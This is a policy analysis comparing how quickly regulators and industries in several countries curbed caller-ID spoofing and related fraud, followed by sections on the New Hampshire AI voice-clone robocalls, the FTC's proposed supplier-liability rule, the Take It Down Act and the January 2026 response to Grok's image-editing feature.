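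Supporters think the imbalance is justified because an intimate image spreads within hours and the victim can't undo it. Digital rights groups such as the Electronic Frontier Foundation expect platforms to remove lawful material without checking it carefully, since they risk nothing by removing it and might be penalised for keeping it. They also point out that the takedown provisions carry no penalty for a false request. Both arguments are sound, and a right of appeal would answer much of the criticism without slowing the first removal. The removal duty took effect only in May 2026, so it is too early to know how platforms behave under it.

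### Following a recognised framework

Some state AI laws offer a defence to companies that manage risk in an approved way. Texas's Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act, in force since January 2026, bans certain intentional uses of AI, such as developing a system to incite self-harm. A company can avoid liability if it discovers its own violation through testing, or through an internal review while substantially complying with the AI risk framework of the federal National Institute of Standards and Technology or a similar framework. Only the attorney general can sue, and must first give the company 60 days to fix the violation.

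Colorado's AI law, as first passed in 2024, had a stricter version of the defence. A company had to find the violation, fix it, and be following the NIST framework or an equivalent. The legislature postponed the law's start from February to June 2026 before any company could rely on the defence.

Businesses favour such defences because they offer a known target, and a general framework can outlast changes in the technology. But NIST wrote its framework as voluntary guidance. It describes how to identify, measure and manage risks but sets no minimum standard for companies to meet. A voice-cloning company could document the risk of impersonation, decide to accept it, and still plausibly claim to have followed the framework. Rewarding companies for finding their own faults is a better idea, because it removes a reason not to look for them.

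### When protection speeds up a fix

An outsider has to be able to check whether a carrier took the precaution. Signature verification and database queries can be checked this way, but "good faith" and "substantial compliance" mostly can't. The precaution also has to go beyond what the law already requires. Once signing became compulsory, a carrier with modern equipment earned its protection partly by obeying another rule, so the condition for protection needs to become stricter as ordinary practice improves.

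An expiry date matters at least as much for exemptions. The FCC set one for the small-provider extension and moved that date earlier for the riskiest group. It set none for the token extension, which remains in place although the main reason for it is gone. With a fixed date, a company that still needed the extension would have had to ask for more time and explain why.

Auditing is the step regulators most often delay. FCC staff learned that 272 companies had claimed the wrong exemption only when they read the filings, years after companies began submitting them. INCOMPAS and the Cloud Communications Alliance have proposed that carriers and their analytics firms report what percentage of signed calls reach them with valid signatures and why the rest do not. These figures would let the FCC see which exemptions were doing the most harm.

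An equivalent safe harbour for a voice-cloning company might protect it from customers' claims when it wrongly refuses a job, if it checks the speaker's consent, publishes how often its checks fail in outside tests, and requalifies every two years. It would remain liable for clones it made without checking consent.

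## Faster and slower cases in other countries and industries

The United States was slow to formally take up call signing, but once it did, it moved about as fast as Canada and France. Its large phone companies had to sign calls three years and eleven months after the FCC opened its docket. Canada took three years and ten months to reach the same point, and France began signing calls on a wide scale four years and two months after passing the law that required it.

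Some countries gave phone companies an easier task than signing calls, such as blocking foreign calls that displayed a domestic number. Australia and Finland had such rules in force within about two years.

### Finland stopped false numbers at the border

In summer 2020 the Finnish press reported widely on foreign callers who displayed Finnish numbers and posed as computer technicians or bank staff. The regulator, the Finnish Transport and Communications Agency (Traficom), began workshops with the phone companies in March 2021. That summer Elisa, which has about 40% of the market, tested a blocking system on its own network. According to Elisa, about 75% of the calls arriving from abroad in July 2021 displayed false numbers. This account comes from EUCPN's *Scam call and payment fraud prevention*, an application that Elisa and Traficom wrote for a European crime prevention award.

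Traficom adopted a binding rule against spoofed calls from abroad on 16 May 2022, according to NCSC-FI, Finland's cyber security centre. From 1 July 2022, 46 days later, phone companies had to block calls from abroad that displayed a Finnish landline number. These were the easier cases, because a landline is fixed in place and such calls are usually false. A mobile phone may really be abroad, so the companies had until 2 October 2023 to find a way of checking. They now use a shared service, run by Numpac, to check whether a mobile subscription is outside Finland. If it isn't, they block the call.

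Finns lost €7.1 million to technical support scam calls in 2020 and 2021. Traficom's *Obligations of the Regulation come into effect* (2023) puts the loss in 2022, after landline blocking began, at €600, while the award application puts it at under €3,000. If the higher figure covers the whole year, losses had almost stopped before the rule applied in July, and Elisa's voluntary blocking since 2021 probably explains much of the drop.

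In the first two weeks of the mobile check, about 60% of the calls from abroad with Finnish mobile numbers were fake, and on several days the companies blocked more than 200,000 calls. Traficom later put the number blocked at about half a million a month, or roughly 17,000 a day. The number presumably fell because callers had learned that the method no longer worked.

Criminals kept calling, and the Finnish regulator Traficom warned in 2023 that they could still use foreign numbers, including some beginning with +29 that resemble the 0295 numbers of Finnish authorities. In August 2025 the operator Elisa began letting customers refuse all foreign numbers. Over 10,000 had turned the feature on within about a month, according to Elisa's *Finnish call blocking solution reveals phone scammers' playbook* (2025).

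Elisa and Traficom attribute their speed to a regulator with the necessary powers and a working group of specialists who had the time and authority to run tests with little hierarchy above them. This is plausible, but it is their own explanation. They also estimate that the system pays for itself within three to five weeks. Outsiders cannot check this because the costs are confidential, and Elisa has a commercial interest because it sells the system abroad. The police loss figures are better evidence because they come from a third party. Europol cited the Finnish model as a good example in October 2025, according to *Finnish innovation stops scam calls*, an Elisa press release.

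### Britain blocked landline numbers and rejected signing

Ofcom, the British communications regulator, published its strategy on scam calls in February 2022. That November it told phone companies to block calls from abroad that carried a false UK "Network Number", which identifies the line to the companies. Callers could still fake the "Presentation Number", which is the one shown to the person called. Ofcom's *Tackling scam calls* records complaints that calls with UK numbers were still coming from abroad, so Ofcom extended the blocking to displayed landline numbers from January 2025.

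Mobile numbers remained exempt because companies could not tell fraudulent calls from those of British customers on holiday. Ofcom's *Tackling scam calls from abroad* (2026) reports that some phone companies thought scammers had moved from landline to mobile numbers after the earlier rules. According to figures Ofcom requested in early 2026, mobile networks were receiving about six times as many calls from abroad with UK mobile numbers as they knew to be genuine, with estimates for individual networks ranging from four to thirteen times. Some of the remaining calls must have been lawful, since firms sell "virtual" mobile numbers that customers can use from anywhere, but Ofcom thinks tens or even hundreds of millions of calls a year are spoofed.

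From 15 July 2027, the first UK company to receive such a call is expected to hide the number unless the company can verify it, but the call will still go through. In Ofcom's survey, 24% of phone users said they were likely to answer an unknown UK mobile number and 17% said the same of a withheld one. If people behave as they say, hiding the number would reduce answered calls by less than a third. It would also stop scammers from displaying an innocent subscriber's number, as effectively as blocking the call would.

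Ofcom considered a check like those used in Finland, Poland, Oman and Saudi Arabia. It found that Britain had no shared system to build on, and that some of the other countries had fewer operators or licensed the companies that bring calls in from abroad. Without a list of those companies, a regulator would struggle to organise a common check.

Britain also decided against call signing, at least for now. Ofcom's *Calling Line Identification (CLI) authentication assessment and future roadmap* (2024) gave these reasons:

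- Foreign phone companies would not have to verify their callers, so calls from abroad with foreign numbers would be unlikely to arrive fully verified.
- Signing would not deal with false UK mobile numbers on calls from abroad unless companies also had a way to identify genuine travellers.
- Signing would be complex, costly and slow, and other measures might reduce spoofing sooner.

The American results support most of this reasoning, but Ofcom's alternative will not cover mobile numbers until mid-2027, more than five years after the strategy.

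The British results are mildly encouraging. In February 2026, 37% of phone users said they had received a suspicious call in the previous three months, down from 42% a year earlier, according to Ofcom (2025) and its later statement. Bank figures suggest a larger change. Among people tricked into sending a payment, losses attributed to calls and texts fell by about a quarter, from about £213 million in 2022 (44% of a £485 million total) to about £160 million in 2025 (28% of £576 million). These figures combine calls with texts and depend on how banks classify each case, so blocking may not be the main cause of the fall.

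### France ordered signing and cut off unsigned calls

A French law of 24 July 2020 required phone companies to authenticate callers' numbers and cut off calls that failed, whereas the FCC did not propose a general duty to refuse unsigned calls until May 2026. An amendment tabled in the Assemblée nationale proposed to start by blocking calls from abroad that showed French numbers within three months, with authentication as the only long-term remedy. The authentication duty took effect on 25 July 2023, according to *The Number Authentication Mechanism (MAN)*, a guide by the phone company Sipleo. Mobile Europe reported that wide use began in October 2024 and that further duties on mobile networks followed in January 2025.

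By December 2025 virtually every operator in France was using the system, according to *Keeping consumers informed and better protected, efficient number management* (2025) from Arcep, the French telecoms regulator. Yet spoofing reports on Arcep's complaints site rose from 531 in 2023 to more than 19,000 in 2025, according to its *Combatting scam calls*. Many of the reports come from people who get angry calls from strangers because a scammer has displayed their number. The rise could partly reflect better knowledge of the site. Callers who once made up numbers may also have switched to real mobile numbers, which are harder to filter. But a 36-fold increase during the rollout is hard to reconcile with a system that works well.

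Arcep identified three gaps. Companies couldn't always distinguish French travellers from foreign fraudsters, some old equipment lost the authentication data when it rerouted a call, and some originating companies did not check which numbers their customers were entitled to use. American carriers have the same problems but use different terms for them.

Most of the remedies took effect on 1 January 2026. Companies must hide unverified French mobile numbers on calls from abroad. They must also list in each customer's contract the numbers that the customer may display, and make it technically impossible to display any others. This goes further than the American standards. Arcep also opened an inquiry in January 2026 into every operator authorised to assign French numbers. Arcep may have less trouble with travellers over time, because newer roaming technology verified more than 80% of French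 subscribers' calls from abroad at the end of 2025.

### Canada asked early and compelled late

The Canadian Radio-television and Telecommunications Commission (CRTC) decided in January 2018 that phone companies should sign their internet-protocol calls by 31 March 2019. The decision came a month before the IETF published the signing standard and more than two years before the FCC's order. But it did not make signing a condition of doing business, and the deadline moved to September 2020 and then to June 2021. The CRTC granted the last extension at the request of one company, Rogers, and applied it to all companies.

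The CRTC's *STIR/SHAKEN implementation for Internet Protocol-based voice calls* (2021) made signing a condition of service from 30 November 2021. Canada had asked for signing long before the United States ordered it, but got it five months after the United States did. Some of the delay was unavoidable, since equipment and the body that issues credentials weren't ready in 2019. But when regulators repeatedly extend a deadline on request, vendors and carriers probably have little reason to hurry.

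The CRTC refused to exempt small companies. Their association argued that they connected to the larger carriers over older links, so only a very small part of their traffic could carry signatures. The CRTC answered that waiting for every network to convert could leave Canadians without protection "for years, if not decades". The refusal had limited effect because, at first, only companies with their own allocations of phone numbers could obtain certificates. Other companies' calls could be signed only by a carrier further along the route that did not know the caller, as CRTC (2021) explains.

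In December 2025, the CRTC's *Reduction of reporting requirements for STIR/SHAKEN* ended the twice-yearly reports that most companies had to file. The CRTC wrote that companies were authenticating the "vast majority" of their internet-protocol calls, but it gave no percentage. The statement does not cover calls on older networks or show how many signatures survive to the end of the route, and ending the reports will make this information harder to get.

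Canada made traceback compulsory even later. Participation was voluntary from 2021 until 25 June 2026, when the CRTC's *Mandatory call traceback participation for all providers of voice telecommunications services* (2026) took effect for several thousand providers. Some small companies had objected to the burden, although no company had received more than five traceback requests in a week.

Blocking appears to have stopped more calls than either measure. Steven Harroun, who heads enforcement at the CRTC, said that an AI system the CRTC approved for one carrier in 2021 had blocked billions of suspicious calls (*Steven Harroun to the Standing Committee on Industry and Technology*, 2026). He did not say how many of them were lawful.

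### Australia registered an industry code

The Australian Communications and Media Authority (ACMA) published an action plan against phone scams in November 2019, and an industry code took effect in December 2020. This probably took only about a year because phone companies drafted the code themselves and the regulator could enforce it once it was registered. The companies must identify, trace and block scam calls, share what they learn with one another, and report their totals every quarter.

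Complaints to ACMA about scam calls fell from 14,107 in the year to June 2021 to 1,281 in the year to June 2025, according to Commsrisk. There were 790 in the following nine months, so the decline is continuing, though more slowly. The number of calls blocked also fell, from 256 million in an earlier quarter (Australian Government, *Over one billion telco scams blocked in the last year*) to 109.3 million in January to March 2026 (ACMA, 2026).

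Complaints and blocked calls fell together, which suggests that scammers were making fewer attempts. A regulator can't learn much from the number of blocked calls alone, since it rises both when companies catch more and when scammers try more. But if companies had merely become worse at blocking, complaints should have risen. Some people may now report scams to other bodies, such as the National Anti-Scam Centre, but that is unlikely to explain a 91% fall.

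ACMA has also penalised operators. Its *Action on scams, spam and telemarketing* (2026) reports that phone companies paid more than A$3.3 million in the last quarter of 2025 over breaches that had let fraudsters steal from customers. In early 2026 Lycamobile paid A$376,200 for failing 131 times to check customers' identities when moving mobile numbers. Consumers lost at least A$175,000 as a result. ACMA takes three and a half months on average to finish an investigation. It can also order companies to comply. *Action on scams, spam and telemarketing* (2025) reports that it did this with Buroserv, which had not shared information about scam calls or reported how many it blocked.

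### Google and Yahoo refused unauthenticated email

Email had the same flaw as caller ID, since a sender could put any address in the "from" line. Engineers had remedies by the mid-2000s. SPF lets a domain's owner, such as a bank, publish a list of the servers allowed to send its mail, and DKIM adds a digital signature. DMARC, which dates from 2012, checks that the domain verified by SPF or DKIM matches the one in the address the reader sees. Many senders ignored these remedies for years.

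In October 2023 Google and Yahoo announced that bulk senders would need to use three email authentication standards, SPF, DKIM and DMARC, from February 2024. Google applied this to anyone sending 5,000 or more messages a day to personal Gmail accounts. It first returned temporary errors for some of the mail that failed, then began rejecting a share of it in April 2024. Google later reported that Gmail users had received 65% fewer unauthenticated messages in 2024, a drop of 265 billion. EasyDMARC, which sells DMARC tools, found DMARC records on about 27% of 1.8 million leading domains in 2023 and about 48% in 2025. Microsoft adopted similar rules for its consumer mailboxes in May 2025.

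Four months is very quick, but it makes the companies look faster than they were, because the standards had existed for over a decade and Google could have acted earlier. The two companies could move this quickly because their own users received the bad mail, businesses needed to reach those users, and no rule like a phone company's duty to complete calls stopped mailbox providers from refusing messages.

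Compliance still falls well short of stopping impersonation. A sender can satisfy the rule with a DMARC setting of "none", which tells other mail systems to take no action against mail that fails the DMARC check. A fraudster can also register a domain that resembles a bank's and correctly authenticate mail sent from it, much as a robocaller can rent a real phone number.

### Card networks and the cost of counterfeit cards

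Visa announced in August 2011 that it would change who paid for counterfeit card fraud in American shops. Until then, the bank that issued the card usually bore the loss. From 1 October 2015, if a criminal used a counterfeit copy of a chip card at a terminal that couldn't read chips, the shop's side bore the loss. The issuing bank still paid if the shop had a chip terminal but the bank hadn't issued a chip card. Shops didn't have to buy chip terminals, but those without them would pay for fraud that the terminals would have prevented.

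By December 2018, counterfeit fraud at shops that had upgraded was 76% lower than in September 2015, according to Visa. Fraudsters adapted here too. The Federal Reserve found that in-person card fraud fell from $3.68 billion in 2015 to $2.91 billion in 2016, while phone and online fraud rose from $3.40 billion to $4.57 billion. Total fraud increased by about $400 million in the rule's first full year. Some of the online growth would have happened anyway as people shopped more online, so the total might have been even higher without the chips.

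The networks also gave petrol stations more time, because the stations would have had to replace or open up expensive pumps. The networks moved the deadline from October 2017 to October 2020 and then to April 2021. Private rule-makers seem to postpone deadlines for the same reason the FCC does.

### British payment firms must refund scam victims

Since 7 October 2024, British payment firms have had to reimburse most people whom fraudsters trick into making a bank transfer. The victim's firm and the firm that received the money each pay half, up to a total of £85,000 per claim. The rule took effect eight years after the consumer group Which? formally complained to the regulator about the lack of protection, in September 2016. Banks had offered refunds under a voluntary code from 2019, but unevenly, and returned about 66% of the money in cases closed in 2022. The Payment Systems Regulator reported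 that firms returned 88% in the new rule's first nine months, though this figure covers only claims within the rule's scope.

Refunds help victims, but people lost 19% more to these scams in 2025 than in 2022. It is early to judge, and the rule may have prevented a larger rise. The rule's effect on phone calls is also limited, because the bank pays for a fraud that began on a phone network, while the phone company that carried the false number pays nothing. A bank can delay a suspicious transfer or question the customer, but it can't authenticate a call. Moving the loss to a company speeds up a repair only if that company controls the faulty feature, as the shops did with their terminals.

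### Nobody compelled networks to filter false internet addresses

Every packet of data on the internet carries a source address, which the sending computer can falsify. Attackers use this to send thousands of servers requests that appear to come from a victim, and the servers' replies flood the victim. In May 2000 the IETF published as best practice a recommendation by the engineers Paul Ferguson and Daniel Senie that a network discard any outgoing packet whose source address doesn't belong to it or its customers. The originating network is well placed to do this, just as the originating phone company is well placed to check caller ID.

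More than 26 years later, no general rule requires it. The Spoofer project at CAIDA, an internet measurement group, asks volunteers to run software that sends packets with false source addresses from their connections. In the year to August 2019, at least a quarter of the networks it tested let such packets out. The figure is old, and the volunteers' networks may not be representative.

The usual explanation, that filtering costs the network that does it and benefits others, is only part of the answer. The same project found that at least two-thirds of the networks did not filter incoming packets with source addresses forged to look internal, even though that check protects the network itself. Neglect or fear of blocking genuine customers probably also matters. Outsiders can't easily tell which networks filter, because a test generally needs a computer inside the network, so other networks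 have little basis for refusing traffic from those that don't.

### The cases side by side

The start date for each case below is when a regulator, legislature or private rule-maker took up the problem. The exceptions are Finland, where it is the date of the press coverage, and Britain's refund rule, where it is the date of the Which? complaint. The end date is the main deadline, except in France, where it is the start of wide use.

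| Case | Start and end | Who had to act | Who bears the loss | Can a gatekeeper refuse service? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finland, blocking | Summer 2020 to October 2023 | All Finnish phone companies | Person called | Yes, at the border |
| Australia, blocking code | November 2019 to December 2020 | Phone companies | Person called | Yes, for suspected scam calls |
| Britain, blocking of landline numbers | February 2022 to January 2025 | Phone companies | Person called; payment firms for most transfers since October 2024 | Yes, at the border |
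| Britain, hiding of mobile numbers | February 2022 to July 2027 | Phone companies | As above | Number hidden, call connected |
| France, signing | July 2020 to October 2024 | All phone companies | Person called | Yes, unsigned calls |
| Canada, signing | January 2018 to November 2021 | Several thousand phone companies | Person called | Not for a missing signature alone |
| United States, signing | July 2017 to June 2021 | Thousands of phone companies | Person called | Only for companies missing from the database or under a blocking order |
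| Email | October 2023 to February 2024 | Bulk senders | Recipient | Yes, the mailbox provider |
| Chip cards | August 2011 to October 2015 | Shops and card issuers | Whichever side lacked chip equipment | Not needed, since the loss moved |
| British scam refunds | September 2016 to October 2024 | Payment firms | Both firms, half each, up to the limit | They can delay or refuse a payment |
| Source-address filtering | May 2000, no deadline | Tens of thousands of networks | Victim on another network | Rarely, since outsiders can't see who filters |

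The number of operators only partly explains how quickly fixes happen. Finland's small market made cooperation easier, and Ofcom cited the size of the British market as a difficulty. But Google and Yahoo got a vast number of senders to make changes within months, and the card networks got millions of shops to do so. It seems to matter more whether a company in the path of the traffic can recognise faulty traffic and refuse it. In France, however, phone companies had to refuse unauthenticated calls and complaints still soared. The refusals did not cover calls from abroad that displayed French mobile numbers.

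These eleven cases differ in at least half a dozen ways, so they can't show how much any one factor contributed. They also aren't a representative sample. Elisa had reason to publicise Finland's success, while a country that tried the same thing and failed would have had little reason to apply for an award. The start dates are a matter of judgement. Counting from the publication of DMARC in 2012 would make the email case twelve years long instead of four months. The results aren't comparable either, because Finland measured money, Australia complaints, and Canada signed calls.

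Even in a small set of cases, one counterexample can disprove a general claim. Finland shows that a regulator can stop false domestic numbers without waiting for call signing. France shows that near-universal adoption of signing does not guarantee fewer spoofing reports. In Finland, Britain and the American card industry, fraudsters moved to the nearest open route. This pattern is more convincing than any comparison of speeds because it appears under different rules and in unrelated businesses.

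The United States would have trouble copying Finland directly. Canada and many Caribbean countries share its +1 country code, so a foreign call with a +1 number is often genuine. Many robocallers also use American phone companies or rent American numbers, and a check at the border would not catch their calls. The problem may also be larger, since Altwlkany and colleagues found far more unwanted calls in the United States than in the other countries they measured. An American version of the mobile check would need carriers to share roaming data, as Finland's do. It could stop a foreign caller from displaying the number of an American subscriber who is at home, but it would not stop calls that begin inside the country.

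## What AI providers and platforms have been made to do about impersonation and misuse

Governments have acted against AI misuse within days or weeks when an existing law applied. Imposing new duties on companies that make AI tools or host their output has taken from about two years to more than five. Both speeds appear in the best-known American case, in which a political consultant used a clone of President Biden's voice to discourage people from voting.

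### The New Hampshire calls

On Friday 19 January 2024, Steve Kramer asked Voice Broadcasting, which plays recorded messages to lists of phone numbers, to send out a robocall that Sunday night. At 8:57 the next morning he emailed a script to an acquaintance who knew how to use AI. The acquaintance used voice-cloning software from ElevenLabs to make two recordings and sent them back 76 minutes later. Kramer's father paid $150 for them, according to the FCC's *In the Matter of Steve Kramer* (2024).

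The cloned voice told Democrats in New Hampshire to save their votes for November and skip the primary that Tuesday. Kramer wanted the calls to display a local number because people are more likely to answer one. He searched federal election filings and chose the number of the treasurer of a committee urging voters to write in Biden's name. By 7:12 on Sunday evening, Voice Broadcasting had placed 9,581 calls.

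Lingo Telecom put 3,978 of the calls on the network and signed each one with an A, the strongest attestation. According to the FCC's *In the Matter of Lingo Telecom, LLC* (2024), Lingo gave an A to calls from numbers that Lingo itself had assigned. It also gave an A to calls showing other carriers' numbers if the customer certified that it had identified its own customers and checked their right to use those numbers. Life Corporation, which shared owners with Voice Broadcasting and carried its calls, had signed that certificate and had been a Lingo customer for 16 years. Lingo made no further check.

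In 2011 the Justice Department suggested that spoofing services call a number once to confirm that the customer was allowed to use it, but the FCC declined to require this. Such a call would probably have exposed Kramer's scheme, because it would have reached the household of someone campaigning for the opposite result.

| Date | Event | Days after the calls |
|---|---|---|
| 21 January 2024 | Voice Broadcasting places the calls | 0 |
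| By 27 January 2024 | ElevenLabs suspends the account behind the voice | At most 6 |
| 6 February 2024 | FCC orders Lingo to stop illegal traffic | 16 |
| 8 February 2024 | FCC rules that the 1991 Act covers AI voices | 18 |
| 23 May 2024 | FCC proposes fines of $2 million for Lingo and $6 million for Kramer | 123 |
| 21 August 2024 | Lingo settles for $1 million | 213 |
| 30 September 2024 | FCC issues its $6 million order against Kramer | 253 |
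| 3 December 2024 | FCC refers the unpaid fine to the Justice Department | 317 |
| 13 June 2025 | State jury acquits Kramer | 509 |

This was quick for the FCC, which took more than four years after the last call to reach the same referral in the Rising Eagle case. Kramer helped by giving investigators an interview and his emails, and by not contesting the fine. The penalties were also far higher per call, at about $626 for Kramer's fine and about $251 for Lingo's settlement, compared with 21.5 cents for Rising Eagle.

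Lingo's settlement also required it to appoint a senior manager as compliance officer, write new procedures for signing calls and train staff to follow them. The FCC can extend the agreement by a year for each lapse. The settlement bound only Lingo, and the FCC did not propose a general rule against relying on a customer's promise until May 2026, 28 months after the calls.

### The verdict and the unpaid fine

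Kramer admitted arranging the calls but said he had meant them as a warning about AI. New Hampshire prosecutors charged him with voter suppression and impersonating a candidate (Ramer, *New Hampshire jury acquits consultant behind AI robocalls mimicking Biden*, 2025). A Belknap County jury acquitted him of every charge (New Hampshire Public Radio, *Political operative who admitted to creating fake Biden robocalls found not guilty*, 2025).

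Kramer lost a civil suit brought by the League of Women Voters and three voters, who also sued the three phone and calling companies. He never appeared in court, so the judge entered a default judgment against him on all four claims, under the Voting Rights Act, the 1991 robocall Act and two state laws. The judge awarded damages to the three voters and barred Kramer from sending deceptive AI-generated political robocalls. The companies had already settled, and two of them, Voice Broadcasting and Life Corporation, acknowledged in their settlement with the League that the call "had the potential to intimidate voters".

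There is no public sign that the government has collected the $6 million. The Justice Department has until September 2029 to sue Kramer, but a suit seems unlikely, since the department actively pursued only two of the nine robocall fines that the FCC referred between January 2018 and November 2023, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Combating Robocalls and Robotexts* (2026). If the department does sue, it will face a lower standard of proof than the prosecutors did in the criminal trial.

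### The company that made the voice tool

No regulator imposed any duty on ElevenLabs, and the steps it took were voluntary. Pindrop, a firm that detects voice fraud, traced the recording to ElevenLabs' software, and ElevenLabs suspended the account once it knew who had made the recording, according to an unnamed source cited by Fortune (2024). In February ElevenLabs changed its policy on impersonating public figures, according to GZERO Media. It had already banned cloning private people's voices without their consent. The FCC's orders mention ElevenLabs only as the source of the software, and the League did not sue it.

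The FCC regulates phone companies and callers, so it had no obvious way to act against a software firm. It fined Kramer for using a spoofed number and pursued Lingo for a false attestation. Neither penalty depended on the AI voice, though the FCC treated the voice as possible further evidence of intent to deceive.

### What the ruling on AI voices did

In a ruling on 8 February 2024, the FCC confirmed that the 1991 Act's limits on an "artificial or prerecorded voice" apply to voices made with AI, so callers generally need consent to use them. The FCC could decide this 18 days after the New Hampshire calls because it was interpreting an existing law and had opened an inquiry into AI and robocalls the previous November.

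The ruling mattered less for the New Hampshire calls than its timing suggests, because Kramer's message was a recording and the Act already covered recordings, whatever produced the voice. It matters more for software that holds a live conversation, since a company might otherwise have argued that such a call used no prerecorded or artificial voice. The ruling bound callers and did not change the duties of ElevenLabs, Voice Broadcasting's phone supplier or Lingo.

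The FCC proposed further rules in August 2024. Its *Implications of Artificial Intelligence Technologies on Protecting Consumers From Unwanted Robocalls* (2024) would define an AI-generated call and require callers to disclose their use of AI, both when asking for consent to call and during the calls. Comments closed on 25 October 2024, according to the law firm Wiley's *FCC Sets October Comment Deadlines on NPRM for AI-Generated Calls and Texts* (2024).

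The FCC appears not to have adopted a final rule in the 28 months since the proposal. As of May 2026, a bill to require disclosure when a robocall uses AI to imitate a human was still pending in Congress, and it would be largely redundant if the FCC had adopted its own rule. Meanwhile, the agency had turned to cutting robocall rules. In October 2025 it proposed simplifying or dropping several it considered outdated, including one on abandoned calls, according to Kelley Drye's *Look Who's Calling*.

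On 31 August, before the 2026 midterm elections, the Club for Growth, a conservative economic policy group, asked the FCC to waive the consent requirement for political groups' calls to mobile phones using artificial or prerecorded voices. Callers would have to let people opt out and could ring each person at most three times in thirty days. The group argued that the law already allows such calls to landlines without consent, and that AI would help campaigns reach voters in more languages (Swenson, 2026, *FCC considers allowing more political robocalls before midterms*). Anna Gomez, the only Democrat among the commissioners, predicted "a tsunami of robocalls and misinformation".

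Laws against deceiving or intimidating voters would have stayed in force, and so would the spoofing ban. But those laws depend on the caller's intent or the message's effect, and the New Hampshire jury acquitted a man who admitted arranging the calls. A consent rule is much easier to enforce because it depends only on whether the person agreed to be called. The day after comments closed, EconoTimes' *Schumer Urges FCC to Reject AI Political Calls as Comment Period Closes* (2026) reported an FCC spokesperson's statement that the agency had no plans to issue an order on the petition.

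### The plan to make suppliers liable

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) came closest to imposing a duty that would have covered a company like ElevenLabs. In October 2022 it proposed a rule against impersonating governments and businesses, including a clause on supplying the means to do so. It finalized the ban in March 2024, 26 months after first asking for comments, but left out the supplier clause because it concluded from the comments that the clause needed more work.

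The FTC tried again immediately with its *Trade Regulation Rule on Impersonation of Government and Businesses* (2024), which proposed to ban the impersonation of individuals and to make suppliers liable if they knew, or had reason to know, that a customer would use their goods or services for unlawful impersonation. The agency announced the proposal in February, weeks after the New Hampshire calls, and cited voice cloning as a reason for it.

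Six groups asked for a hearing, and all six disputed the supplier clause:

- The Consumer Technology Association, TechNet and the Software & Information Industry Association, which represent technology companies, asked whether it would oblige firms to police misuse, what that would cost, and whether it would discourage useful products.
- Andreessen Horowitz, a venture capital firm that had invested in ElevenLabs, objected to liability for what a company merely had reason to know.
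- TechFreedom, a think tank, raised the same objection and asked whether Section 230 would protect AI tools.
- The Abundance Institute, which promotes new technology, argued that existing law reaches suppliers only when they pass on a false statement themselves, and that the FTC had not found one case of this.

The FTC maintained that the law already forbade supplying the means of deception, so the clause would not change what was legal or add compliance costs. This position was awkward because, if it was correct, the clause could hardly have done much to make voice-cloning companies check for consent. Checking would have cost the companies money, so the trade groups were right to ask how much if the clause would have made them do it.

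The phrase "reason to know" is hard to apply because every voice-cloning company knows that some unidentified customers are fraudsters. If that general knowledge is enough, the clause in effect requires companies to screen every customer. If a company must have reason to suspect a particular customer, it could avoid liability by asking few questions. The FTC already uses a narrower test against firms that help illegal telemarketers, under which a firm is liable if it knows of the fraud or deliberately avoids knowing. Applied to voice cloning, this test would cover a company that ignored complaints about an account, but not one that had never received any.

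In December 2024 the FTC decided not to proceed with the clause "at this time", according to its notice in the *Federal Register*. The FCC had used the same words in 2011 about checks by spoofing services. The FTC moved forward with the proposed ban on impersonating individuals and scheduled a hearing on it for January 2025. Andreessen Horowitz and the software association both supported that ban. As with caller ID, the industry resisted a rule against suppliers while accepting one against the people committing the abuse.

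### Removing intimate images within 48 hours

The Take It Down Act, which President Trump signed on 19 May 2025, imposes the clearest American duty on platforms so far. It made publishing intimate images without consent a crime and gave platforms a year to set up a removal process. The removal duty covers websites, apps and online services where users can post their own material. Platforms must remove an image and its duplicates within 48 hours of a valid request, according to Orrick's *Nonconsensual Intimate Images Online* (2026). A request must identify the image, state in good faith that the person shown did not consent to its publication, and include a signature and contact details.

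Congress took eleven months to pass the bill, and platforms then had a year to comply, for a total of 23 months. But people had been posting fake pornographic videos of real women since late 2017, so the mandate lag from the first widely reported harm is about eight and a half years, close to the nine years and three months for call signing.

The FTC (2026) began enforcing the duty on 19 May 2026 and opened a website for complaints about platforms that fail to act. Platforms risk a civil penalty of $53,088 for each violation. The FTC (2026) has suggested that they give each request a tracking number and keep the victim informed. The agency sent reminders to companies including Amazon, Apple, Meta, Microsoft, TikTok and X in the week before the deadline, according to ABA Journal's *FTC warns companies to comply with Take It Down Act* (2026).

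The FTC took the first enforcement step a day after the deadline, when it wrote to 12 companies offering "nudify" tools, which turn a photo of a clothed person into a fake nude. It warned them that their sites seemed to have no process for requesting the removal of images. The letters were not formal findings, but the FTC advised the companies to comply immediately.

The agency had to complain about a missing request form because the Act makes a nudify company remove an image that appears on its site but does not make it stop producing such images for customers. If a customer downloads the fake and sends it to classmates, the company may have nothing on its site to remove.

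### Grok in January 2026

The response to Grok, the AI model that Elon Musk's xAI built into the social network X, shows how fast an operator can change a feature when several governments press it at once. In late December 2025, X added a button that let users edit any posted image with Grok. People used it to undress women and some children in photos others had posted.

The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group that X had earlier sued, estimated in January 2026 that Grok produced about 3 million sexualised images in the eleven days to 8 January, including about 23,000 that appeared to show children. It extrapolated both figures from a sample of 20,000 images, so the figure for children is especially uncertain. If the true total were half the estimate, Grok would still have produced well over 100,000 sexualised images a day.

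| Date in 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| 2 January | India's technology ministry gives X 72 hours to report what it has done; French ministers report the images to prosecutors |
| 5 January | Britain's Ofcom contacts X and demands an explanation by 9 January |
| 8 January | The European Commission orders X to keep all its documents about Grok until the end of the year |
| 9 January | X limits Grok's image tools on the network to paying subscribers |
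| 10 January | Indonesia blocks Grok |
| 11 January | Malaysia blocks Grok |
| 12 January | Ofcom opens a formal investigation under the Online Safety Act |
| 14 January | California's attorney general opens an investigation; X says Grok will no longer edit images of real people into revealing clothing |
| 16 January | California's attorney general orders xAI to stop producing such images |
| 26 January | The European Commission opens a formal investigation under the Digital Services Act |

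X changed the feature twelve days after the first regulator's letter setting a deadline, before any regulator had reached a final decision or imposed a fine. Indonesia and Malaysia had the strongest immediate power because their blocks, like the FCC's blocking orders, took effect without proof of a violation. Bad publicity and the risk of losing advertisers or app-store listings may have mattered as much as regulatory pressure.

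The first fix, charging for the tool, was weak. It gave X a payment record for each user, which could help identify offenders, but anyone willing to pay could still use the feature, and Grok's separate app and website stayed open. The second fix changed the feature itself. X could make it quickly because one company controlled the model, the button and the network on which the images appeared, which is more control than any phone company has ever had over a call.

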